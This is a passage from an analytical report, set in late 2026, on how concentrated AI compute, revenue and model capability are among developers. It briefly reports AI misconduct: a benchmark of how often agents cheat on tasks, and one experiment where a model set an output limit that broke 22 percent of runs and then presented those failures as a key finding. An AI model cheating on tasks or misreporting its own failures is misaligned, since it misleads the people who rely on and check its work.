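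The five developers' share of operating compute depends on how quickly buyers get their chips running. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of those were running by then, and the five developers used 38 percent of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running, and the five developers used 51 percent.

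Under the middle assumption, the five developers contribute only about 325 points to a worldwide HHI. The effective number of users would be about 31 if thousands of small users shared the remaining 62 percent, and 19 if twenty equal users shared it. An analyst could therefore use the same five medians to argue that AI has four or five powers or that it has dozens.

The right denominator depends on the forecast. For a race to build the most capable model, the five developers' combined compute is the better denominator, since chips used to pick advertisements aren't being used to build frontier models. Their owners could reassign them, though. Meta turned sharply towards frontier AI in late 2025 and already had a large fleet of chips to draw on. A forecast about who could dominate the world's AI as a whole should count all the chips.

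The five leading developers' share of all chips sold rose from about 22 to 31 percent during 2025, because their capacity grew about 4.2 times while the world's stock roughly tripled. The 2024 figures are uncertain, but they suggest that the group's capacity was growing faster than everyone else's while its members stayed close to one another.

### How long the leaders' share can grow

Epoch AI illustrates what would happen if this continued. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's capacity and quadruple it every year, while the world's total triples. After t years,

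their share = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

The share doubles from 20 to 40 percent after ln 2 / ln(4/3), or about 2.4 years, and reaches 80 percent after about 4.8 years. The formula gives more than 100 percent after 5.6 years, so the two growth rates must converge before then.

The result is very sensitive to the gap between the two rates:

| Leaders' yearly growth | World's yearly growth | Years to 40% | Years to 80% |
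|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 4× | 2.5× | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 3× | 2.5× | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| 3× | 3× | never | never |

Newer data doesn't settle which row applies. Luke Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the capacity sold each quarter has grown more slowly, about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity will also slow towards 2.5 times a year.

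Josh You finds in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending on computing is growing about threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Capacity can grow at a different rate from spending. Chips have usually become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, which would make capacity grow faster than spending, but the price of renting them rose by about 30 percent in early 2026. Anthropic had less capacity than OpenAI in 2025, so its faster growth would make the two more equal even as their combined share of the world's total increased.

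Dylan Patel, the founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, has made a testable forecast with a date and a threshold. According to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, he predicts that Anthropic and OpenAI will control most of the world's usable AI computing capacity by 2028. He expects the two companies to be taking half of all new capacity by the end of 2027, and each new generation of chips does three to five times as much work per watt as the last. New chips would therefore soon provide more capacity than all the old ones combined, and whoever bought them would hold most of the total.

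Fourfold annual growth in the leading AI developers' compute could end if money or chips run out. Total investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output, and was taking up most of the big cloud companies' operating profits. While the leaders have a small share of compute, they can grow faster than the industry by taking capacity that would otherwise have gone to other users. Once they have most of it, they can grow only as fast as the industry. Epoch AI estimates that sustaining fourfold growth would then require investment to more than double every year. If investment were $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to exceed $8 trillion in 2030, which is hard to imagine unless AI has greatly accelerated the whole economy by then.

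Borrowing seems unlikely to be the first limit. Investors lent nearly $50 billion for Anthropic's expansion, which the company announced when its annual revenue was running below $9 billion. But its costs are growing quickly. *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the company told US regulators it expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, about $448 billion of it before the end of 2030. Much of the revenue that must cover this spending doesn't come from long-term contracts, so a bad year for sales could force Anthropic to give up capacity.

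### Renting from a rival

In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, which has a competing AI lab, $1.25 billion a month to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre near Memphis, and part of the larger Colossus 2. Google agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month, starting in October. Google also competes with Anthropic and is one of its main suppliers. According to Parekh's (2026) summary in *AI*, a draft of Anthropic's filing included commitments of $111 billion to Google's cloud business and $31 billion to Microsoft's.

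These deals can change the concentration of compute use without changing the concentration of ownership. Colossus 1 had about 276,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Counting them as used by Anthropic instead of SpaceXAI in the December figures raises the HHI for use from about 2,220 to 2,340 and lowers the effective number from 4.5 to 4.3. The rise of about 125 points would count as significant under the Department of Justice's merger guideline.

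SpaceX rented out compute instead of reserving its whole fleet for its own lab. This fits Barnett's comparison with Amazon, but SpaceX competes with its tenant and may not renew the lease. Google's position is even stronger because it has also guaranteed part of the rent on data centres meant for Anthropic. At one of them, Lake Mariner in New York, Google could take over the lease if Fluidstack, the intermediary between the developer and Anthropic, stopped paying.

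A forecaster would therefore learn more about control from the contracts than from the chip counts, especially from how long the contracts last and who may end them early. Outsiders see only some of these terms. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate their compute, which would at least replace some of the guesswork about use.

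### Chip suppliers and countries

There are fewer companies further up the supply chain. Nvidia had sold more than 13 million of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Google's TPUs made up nearly 4 million more. The effective number of chip designers was therefore only about two. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled in one quarter to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Nvidia depends on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make its most advanced chips.

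Supplying chips gives a company less control than owning a data centre, because a supplier can't easily take back a chip it has sold. But if the world's computing capacity triples every year, two thirds of it is less than a year old. If a company kept all its chips but couldn't buy new ones for a year, its share of that capacity would fall by two thirds.

China shows how this works for a whole country. US export controls restrict sales to China of advanced chips and of the lithography machines needed to make the densest ones. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia will make 6 million. Each Huawei chip will have about a seventh of the performance of an Nvidia chip, so Huawei's total computing capacity will be roughly 25 times smaller. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay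 about four years behind until 2030. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of its cooling equipment to estimate that it has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and their share was falling. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relaying a South China Morning Post report, Chinese users were renting the equivalent of about 1 million H100s from foreign clouds in 2026, roughly as much as Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. The article forecasts that this will rise to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. China can use the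 rented chips, but a foreign provider or government could cut off access.

Other measures make China look closer to an equal. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds up the computing used to train notable models and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. This total covers only models whose training compute Epoch AI has been able to estimate, and it excludes the chips that serve customers. By ownership, the five US companies' 71 percent share puts the effective number of countries below two, however many others share the rest.

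### Readings that would change the forecast

Assuming installation takes three months, OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 18 percent of operating capacity at the end of 2025. If Epoch AI's illustration is right, they would have about a third by the end of 2027. A share near that level would be evidence of consolidation among developers, especially if cloud companies had also started keeping capacity for their own labs instead of renting it to rivals. A share still around 20 percent would be evidence against consolidation, as would growth in the number of developers able to rent enough capacity to train a frontier model.

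If two companies together held a third of the world's capacity, that would not mean that either was on course to control most of it. OpenAI started with about 11 percent. The sample forecast of a single dominant controller sets the threshold at more than half by the end of 2029. To reach that, OpenAI's capacity would have to outgrow the world's by about 46 percent a year for four years. With the 33 percent annual advantage in Epoch AI's illustration, it would reach only about 34 percent. Google, counted by the chips it owns, would need an advantage of 19 percent a year to pass half. If the US government counts as the controller of every US company's chips, it already controlled more than half of the world's capacity in early 2024.

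## Measure revenue, entry and changes of leader

Revenue helps show which developers can keep paying for computing capacity. But the most widely quoted revenue figures are projections from a few weeks of sales, and the two largest developers calculate theirs differently.

### What an $81 billion run rate means

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026, which required it to file its accounts with US regulators. In an amendment dated 10 November, it gave its run rate as about $81 billion on 31 October. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, gives the company's formula:

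run rate = 13 × (usage fees over the last 28 days) + 12 × (monthly subscription fees)

The filing also includes revenue under standard US accounting rules, which was $16.956 billion for July to September. Four such quarters would total $67.8 billion, about $13 billion less than the run rate. Most of the difference arises because the run rate is based on October, when sales were higher than in the summer.

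Run rate and reported revenue agree when they cover the same months. Anthropic's run rate passed $65 billion at the end of July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO*, and Ehsan calculates that it was about $71 billion at the end of September. If August's run rate was halfway between, revenue for the three months was (65 + 68 + 71) / 12, or $17.0 billion, almost exactly what Anthropic reported.

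The run rate describes one month reasonably well but is a poor basis for extrapolation. Anthropic's rose by 9 percent over August and September combined, then by 14 percent in October alone. Compounded over a year, the first pace would multiply the run rate by 1.7 and the second by nearly five. Anthropic states in the filing that the figure is not a forecast and has not been independently verified, and that its growth will slow, perhaps sharply. The run rate can also include fees from customers whom Anthropic later finds to have broken its usage policies.

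### Why OpenAI's figure isn't comparable

Many customers buy AI through a cloud company, which keeps part of the price. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains how Anthropic and OpenAI record these sales. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for Anthropic's models, Anthropic can book the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense, which is called gross booking. OpenAI uses net booking for certain partner sales, recording only its own share. Both methods comply with the accounting rules.

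The choice of method makes a large difference. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in late September that OpenAI's run rate was close to $70 billion. That figure turned out to follow Anthropic's method, because investors wanted a like-for-like comparison. By OpenAI's own method, the run rate was $50 billion. Anthropic's was then about $71 billion, which is about 40 percent more than the $50 billion figure but practically level with the $70 billion one.

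OpenAI's latest figure is also roughly $50 billion. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the run rate at the end of November was about the same as two months earlier and some 20 percent below the company's internal expectations. If partner sales still add two fifths, OpenAI's figure would be $70 billion by Anthropic's method. Anthropic's figure from a month earlier, $81 billion, is 16 percent higher than this adjusted figure and 62 percent higher than the unadjusted one.

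Converting Anthropic's revenue to the net method gives a different answer again. Cloud marketplaces supplied 48 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). If the clouds keep a fraction c of those sales,

net revenue = gross revenue × (1 − 0.48c)

An illustrative cut of 20 percent reduces $81 billion to about $73 billion, which is still 46 percent above OpenAI's revenue. Net revenue is what each developer receives, so it is the better guide to who can afford more chips. Gross revenue, which is what customers spend on each developer's models, is a better guide to whose models they rely on.

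Neither includes what a developer spends. OpenAI told investors that it had $10 billion in revenue in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that its operating loss that quarter was $13.5 billion, compared with $567 million for Anthropic. But a company can survive such losses for a while if investors have already supplied the money. OpenAI reportedly has $130 billion on its balance sheet and expects to burn $45 billion in 2026. At that rate the money would last almost three years, so a few months of flat sales won't force it to stop competing.

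### How much of the industry two companies have

Estimates of the two companies' joint share have the same problem, and they also combine figures from different dates. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the companies' combined run rate at $105 billion in August 2026. It also cites an estimate by the research group Exponential View that the whole generative AI industry's run rate was around $175 billion in June. Dividing the August figure by the June figure gives 60 percent.

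The numerator is newer than the denominator, which makes the share too large. Anthropic and OpenAI together had a run rate of about $55 billion at the end of March and took around four months to reach $105 billion. That is growth of 17.5 percent a month. At the end of June, their combined run rate would have been about $89 billion, or 51 percent of the industry. In general, if the numerator is m months newer and both figures grow by a fraction g each month, the calculation overstates the share by a factor of

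(1 + g)ᵐ

In a slow industry this hardly matters. Here a single month's mismatch adds nine percentage points.

The accounting mismatch makes the share too small. The $105 billion combines about $65 billion that Anthropic booked gross with about $40 billion from OpenAI, whose figure omits part of what customers paid. Exponential View has removed double counting from its industry total, so each dollar should appear once however the companies split it. You and Bye say this total was approaching $200 billion by late August. The table rounds it to $200 billion and assumes that OpenAI's partner sales would add two fifths to its revenue, as they did in September.

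| Method | Two companies | Industry | Joint share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figures | $105bn (August) | $175bn (June) | 60% |
| Both at the end of June | $89bn | $175bn | 51% |
| Both in August | $105bn | $200bn | 53% |
| Both in August, gross booking | $121bn | $200bn | 61% |
| Both in August, net booking with a 20% cloud cut | $99bn | $200bn | 49% |

The simple 60 percent may therefore be about right for customer spending, but only because its two errors nearly cancel. Half is a better estimate for what the developers receive. A forecaster who compared the 60 percent with a properly dated 53 percent next year would wrongly infer a decline.

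As with compute, a company's share of revenue depends on which companies are counted. You and Bye report that, apart from Anthropic and OpenAI, every company devoted to developing models, including the Chinese labs and Mistral, had a run rate below $1 billion in late 2025 or 2026. Even if ten of them had earned the full billion, Anthropic and OpenAI would have had more than 90 percent of the group's revenue. The rest of the industry's revenue presumably goes mostly to companies such as Google and Microsoft, which also sell many other products, and to makers of applications.

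The two companies' half of the industry's revenue is far more than their share of operating compute, which was about 18 percent at the end of 2025. Part of the gap comes from what counts as AI revenue. When Meta uses AI to choose which posts people see, the income appears as advertising, and a free open-weight model may earn its developer nothing. Revenue shares measure who leads in selling AI, but they miss most of the AI that companies use internally.

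Leading the AI industry also doesn't mean much for world power while the industry is small. Its revenue is around a thousandth of the world economy, according to You and Bye. If revenue tripled every year and the economy stood still, the two would be equal after 6.3 years (ln 1,000 / ln 3). They call that extrapolation very naive, but it shows why the same market share could matter far more in 2030.

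### How Anthropic took the lead

We can learn little from a company's large market share about contestability, which is how easily rivals can displace a leader. At the beginning of 2025, Anthropic had about $1 billion of the two companies' combined $6.5 billion in revenue. By the end of July 2026, it had about $65 billion of their $105 billion. We can't detect such a reversal with the HHI, which is 5,200 both before and after two companies with 60 and 40 percent of a market trade places.

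Epoch AI had projected the change of leader by fitting an exponential curve to each company's run rate from the point at which it first reached $1 billion. OpenAI was growing 3.4 times a year and Anthropic 10 times. When both curves are exponential, the time until the follower catches up is

years to crossover = ln(leader's revenue / follower's revenue) / ln(follower's growth / leader's growth)

At those rates, a follower with half the leader's revenue would need about eight months to catch up, or nearly a year if its growth slowed to sevenfold a year. Epoch AI's central estimate for the crossover was August 2026, at a run rate of about $43 billion, with a 90 percent interval from February 2026 to April 2027. It also found signs that Anthropic's growth had already slowed to sevenfold, which would have moved the date to December.

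The crossover fell inside the interval but may have come earlier than the central estimate. Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion at the start of 2026 and more than tripled in the first quarter, to over $27 billion at the end of March. That was about half of the two companies' combined $55 billion. If OpenAI had booked its sales gross, Anthropic would have passed it somewhat later, closer to Epoch AI's date. You and Bye caution that the reported figures and their dates are too uncertain for precise calculations of this kind.

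Simple extrapolation predicted revenue well, and better than the companies' own plans did. Anthropic had told investors to expect growth of fourfold or less in 2026, but its run rate grew ninefold by the end of October. However, extrapolation assumes that growth rates stay constant, and Epoch AI's interval reflects only noise in the data. Extrapolation would not have predicted a stall like OpenAI's in the autumn.

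OpenAI once had more than five times Anthropic's revenue but lost its lead in about a year and a half. This reversal is some evidence against the forecast of a single dominant agent, because an early commercial lead did not become permanent. But the feedback loop in which revenue buys compute and compute improves AI may have been too weak until recently to preserve a lead. If coding agents have made that loop much stronger, Anthropic could keep a lead that OpenAI could not. On a common accounting basis, the two companies' revenues were still about level in September, so a widening gap through 2027 would be more informative than the change of leader.

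Prices offer a little evidence about how much competition the new leader faces. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, or 3.5 percent of its third-quarter revenue. Rivals' price cuts may have forced Anthropic to lower its prices, but a leader can also lower prices because its models have become cheaper to run.

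### Counting entrants

Anthropic was already an established company when it took the lead, so its rise doesn't show whether newcomers can still enter the market. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 9 developers of language models for cognitive tasks such as reasoning and coding in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. The number of active text models rose from 22 to 453.

A count of all developers includes companies whose models hardly anyone would choose. The OECD therefore also counts the developers with models on what it calls the AI Economic Frontier, which consists of the cheapest text models available each month at each level of quality. It measures quality as a weighted average of results on common benchmarks and compares prices per token, the small unit of text by which developers charge.

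Take four imaginary models:

| Model | Quality | Price per million tokens | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | $10 | Yes |
| B | 50 | $2 | Yes |
| C | 45 | $3 | No, because B is better and cheaper |
| D | 30 | $0.20 | Yes |

If a newcomer offered a quality of 62 for $8, model A would drop off the frontier. The OECD finds that models typically stay on the frontier for only a few months, and that both technology giants and specialised labs lose their places. The number of developers on the frontier rose from two to eight in about three years.

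Eight developers can be on this frontier even if fewer than eight can build the most capable models. Model D is half as good as model A, yet its developer counts just as much. A cheap, adequate model is competition for the best ones when a buyer wants to summarise emails, but it's much less relevant to whether one project could outdo all the others in military planning or AI research. The frontier also depends on list prices, which a rich company can set below cost to win customers.

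Prices for a given quality fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, or by about half each year. The cost of a task may not have fallen, because AI agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do. If an agent uses ten times as many tokens at a fifth of the price, the task costs twice as much.

Forecasters also need to read the entry and revenue figures together. Dozens of companies can now develop a language model, but only two of those that specialize in the business earn more than a few billion dollars a year. A third and fourth reaching that scale would support a forecast of stable multipolarity. By 2028, a newcomer with a tenth of the industry's revenue would support it more strongly than another change of leader between Anthropic and OpenAI.

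The OECD itself does not conclude that the market is safe from concentration. It expects the structural risks to grow, and three of its warnings describe ways in which a contested market could close:

- **Vertical integration.** A company that owns data centres, models and popular software can favour its own products, bundle them, and make it costly for customers to leave. Contestability can decline in this way even while model prices fall.
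- **Selective access.** A developer can offer its most capable models only to chosen customers, such as large cloud, cybersecurity or financial companies. Everyone else then competes with weaker tools.
- **Feedback loops.** Data from users and AI that helps to improve itself could make an early lead grow, as in Sytsma's model.

The OECD cites search engines and social media as markets where control of critical inputs and gateways eroded competition. The comparison is useful, but AI customers may find it easier to switch than social media users, who leave their friends behind when they leave a network. A programmer can often send the same request to another company's model by changing a few lines of code. Switching will become harder if agents accumulate years of a company's records and permissions. Observers could track how easily customers switch by recording how many large customers use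 models from two or more developers, and how much of their work they move when a better model appears.

### Owners behind the developers

Market share figures count Amazon, Google and Anthropic as separate companies, but after Anthropic's share offering, Amazon was due to own 14.7 percent of Anthropic and Google 13.7 percent. Both also rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models and sell rival AI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Amazon also holds notes that it could convert into shares, which would raise its stake to 23.8 percent, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and other suppliers agreed to buy $26 billion of stock in the offering.

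These stakes carry almost no formal control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its strategic partners mainly hold non-voting shares. A company owned by the founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic can elect most of the board. The partners' shares generally gain votes only when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so Amazon and Google cannot gain control simply by keeping them.

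Even a passive stake can weaken competition. Suppose Google takes a customer from Anthropic, and the contract is worth $100 in profit to whichever company holds it. Google gains $100, but its 13.7 percent stake in Anthropic loses $13.70 in value, so its net gain is $86.30. Amazon has a similar reason to compete slightly less hard. The effect is modest with stakes this small, and the stakes also give both companies a reason to keep supplying Anthropic with chips.

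One way to allow for such ties is to calculate concentration twice, once with the companies separate and once with linked companies merged. In the compute estimates for the end of 2025, the five leading developers had an HHI of about 2,220. Merging Google DeepMind and Anthropic would add 2 × 25.84 × 19.42, or about 1,000 points, and reduce the effective number of developers from 4.5 to 3.1. This greatly overstates the effect of a non-voting 13.7 percent stake, but it gives an upper bound on how much concentration the separate calculation could miss because of this one link.

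A count of firms can also fail to reflect outright acquisitions. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and later bought Cursor, a coding tool that had let programmers choose among rival developers' models. SpaceX had no frontier models before it bought xAI, so the number of developers stayed the same and the merger formula 2ab gave zero. But one controller now has a rocket and satellite business, some of the world's largest data centres, a frontier lab and a product through which that lab's competitors reach customers. If Cursor began to steer its users towards xAI's models, competing developers would lose sales even if the number of companies and the quality of their models stayed the same.

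## Measure the lead of the best models, released and unreleased

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had almost 50% more computing capacity than Anthropic, but in November 2026 Anthropic released the highest-scoring model so far. More chips and money don't reliably produce better models, so a forecaster has to measure the models too. Measuring models is harder than counting chips because developers decide when outsiders can test a model, and some models are never released to the public.

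### How the ECI combines benchmarks

Researchers usually test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Each benchmark is useful only for a while, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100 percent, and scores at either end barely separate better models from worse ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by putting all models and benchmarks on one scale, using a technique that educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams.

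The formula, from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, or ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, meaning how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch AI estimates C, D and α for all models and benchmarks together by fitting them to the whole table of results.

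The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes, 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59 percent on WeirdML and 72 percent on ARC-AGI. So a model that scores 59 percent on WeirdML and another that scores 72 percent on ARC-AGI are about equally capable, even if neither has taken the other's test.

Epoch AI fixed the index's scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, and Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test. When the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the research organisation METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. But *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the size of each step on such a scale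 comes from modelling assumptions. So even if a 5-point lead is real, we may not know how much extra ability it represents.

A model's score can also change when the model hasn't, because each new batch of results changes the whole fit. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. By late October, Epoch AI had them at 169 and 166. Taking one score from each list could give a gap of 5 points or zero.

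The error bars also need to be read carefully. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes the statistical method that Epoch AI adopted in November, which lets it compare two models directly. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a 99 percent probability that Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1, although only about 3 points separate them. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had the same rounded score in October, but there is a 72 percent probability that Astra is better.

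### Gaps in points and lags in months

Meta's Muse Spark, released on 8 April 2026, shows how to convert a gap in points into a lag in months. Epoch AI scored it at 155.1. The best public model that day was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro with 157.7, so Meta was 2.6 points behind. OpenAI had first passed 155.1 on 5 February with GPT-5.3 Codex, so Meta's lag was two months.

A follower's lag grows by a month every month until the follower releases a better model, and then drops suddenly. In early September, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 157, about where OpenAI had been in March. A forecaster who checked that week would have put Google six months behind. On 13 October, Google released Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 166, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, placed it 3 points below the top. It is therefore fairest to measure a follower's lag just after it releases a model, or to average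 the lag over a year.

The average pace of progress gives a rough way to convert points into months. The top score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 174 with Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. That is 24 points in 15 months, or 1.6 points a month. Fable 5.2 beat the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra, by 5 points, which is about three months of progress at that pace.

OpenAI closed the 5-point gap in about a week. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and Epoch AI found it roughly level with Fable 5.2. Nobody trains and tests a frontier model in a week, so OpenAI must have had GPT-6.2 Astra nearly finished when Fable 5.2 came out. Much of the gap therefore came from the difference in release dates.

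The latest scores that allow a like-for-like comparison are:

| Developer | Model and date | Distance from the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, ECI 174 (9 November 2026) | Leader |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, ECI 169 (9 November); then GPT-6.2 Astra | 5 points, then about level |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon, ECI 166 (23 October) | 3 points |
| xAI | Grok 4.6, 61 on a different index (12 August) | 2 points on that index |
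| Meta | Muse Spark, ECI 155 (8 April) | 2.6 points |

The rows have different dates, so they can't be ranked against one another. For example, Meta's 2.6-point gap would be almost 19 points if Muse Spark were still its best model when Fable 5.2 came out.

The figure for xAI is from *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Grok 4.6 was level with OpenAI's best model and 2 points behind Anthropic's. It scored 5 points higher than Grok 4.5, a gain made in little more than a month. On the ECI, xAI had been level with OpenAI in July 2025, when Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3 both scored about 147. Since then, xAI has fallen well behind and caught up again at least once.

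The developer in first place changes often. Google took the lead in November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro, and OpenAI took it back in December. Google led again for two weeks in February and March 2026, until GPT-5.4 Pro came out. Later in the year the lead moved between OpenAI and Anthropic. Several of these leads were only a point or two and may be statistical noise, since the 90 percent interval for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone ran from 154 to 165. No developer has stayed well ahead of the others for long, which is evidence against a decisive lead so far. But Google, OpenAI and Anthropic account for all of these changes, so they are little evidence of whether a newcomer could reach first place.

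### Whether one model wins everywhere

An average score can hide differences between kinds of work. The forecast that general systems will push out independent specialists would look stronger if one general model were best at every kind of work. A project that was increasing its lead over the rest should score highest on most tests as well as overall.

According to Lee, GPT-6 Astra led overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested recent models on 206 tasks from fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, such as chip design, biology, finance and AI research itself. GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first but was poor at software engineering.

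Other tests rank different models first. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra second on the firm's general index, behind Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis also measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model either got wrong or declined to answer. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gives the rates for Google's models and Opus 5.5. *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), from the security startup Gray Swan, measures how often AI agents cheat on their tasks across 25 scenarios.

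Epoch AI also tests models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning experiments, and grades them by the standard it applies to employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met that standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on the ECI.

| Test | Best result | Some of the others |
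|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis' general index | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra second |
| Tasks in high-value fields (Kan and colleagues) | GPT-6.2 Astra | |
| Epoch AI's own work (Hong) | Fable 5.2, 82% | GPT-6.2 Astra, 65% |
| Guessing, lower is better (Artificial Analysis) | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11%; Opus 5.5, 50%; GPT-6.2 Astra, 59% |
| Cheating, lower is better (Gray Swan) | GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8% | Fable 5.2, 4.1%; Gemini 4 Neon, 8.0%; Grok 4.7, 50.9% |

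Three developers each come first on at least one test, so no model dominated across the board in late 2026.

The rows don't deserve equal weight, because guessing and cheating depend on how a developer trains a model as well as on how capable it is. A model that declined every question would have a perfect guessing rate but be useless. Google's low rates give customers a reason to choose its models for some work, but they don't show that Google could match Anthropic in a race to build better AI.

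The 17-point difference is more interesting because it concerns whole pieces of work. In the previous round, a month earlier, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 65 percent. Anthropic's next release scored 17 points higher, while OpenAI's score did not change. That could be an early sign of a lead that benchmarks miss, or it could be luck, since the October round had only eleven tasks and each model attempted each task once.

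Hong and colleagues also caution against reading 65 percent as two thirds of the way to automation. A model may be earning the easier points. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. If people still have to check and repair a leader's work, a rival whose work needs somewhat more repair can stay in business.

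Cost also complicates the comparison. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, relays Artificial Analysis' figures for Fable 5.2, which scored 65 at an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. Grok 4.6 had scored 61 in August at $0.84 per task. If the tasks were comparable, Fable 5.2 cost over 30 times as much per task for a score 4 points higher. A developer can gain some of its lead on such an index by letting the model work longer, and a rival with spare chips can do the same.

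However, a model could have a decisive lead without being the best in every field. Being far ahead in AI research, hacking and chip design could be enough, even if the model were mediocre at graphic design. Forecasters should therefore track those three fields separately and not wait for one model to lead in all fields.

### What the developers keep back

All of these results come from models that outsiders can test. Axios reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. It also reports that many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

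If companies do that, public scores could become badly misleading. A follower's true lag is

true lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

where each delay is the time between finishing a model and releasing it. Suppose a follower's public models are three months behind the leader's. If the leader waits nine months before releasing a model and the follower waits one, the follower is really 3 + 9 − 1 = 11 months behind. A leader that stopped releasing its best work would even seem to be losing ground.

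Outsiders have had one partial look at unreleased models, when METR scored several unnamed internal Anthropic models alongside public ones on an index similar to the ECI. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026) replotted the results in *dprkay's Shortform* and pointed out that two internal models differed from public models of the same date by only 1.6 or 1.7 points. That is about three weeks of progress at the graph's trend of 29 points a year. Dprkay took each internal model and its public counterpart to be versions of the same underlying model. Internal models therefore aren't always far ahead of public ones, but the lead depends on the strongest ones.

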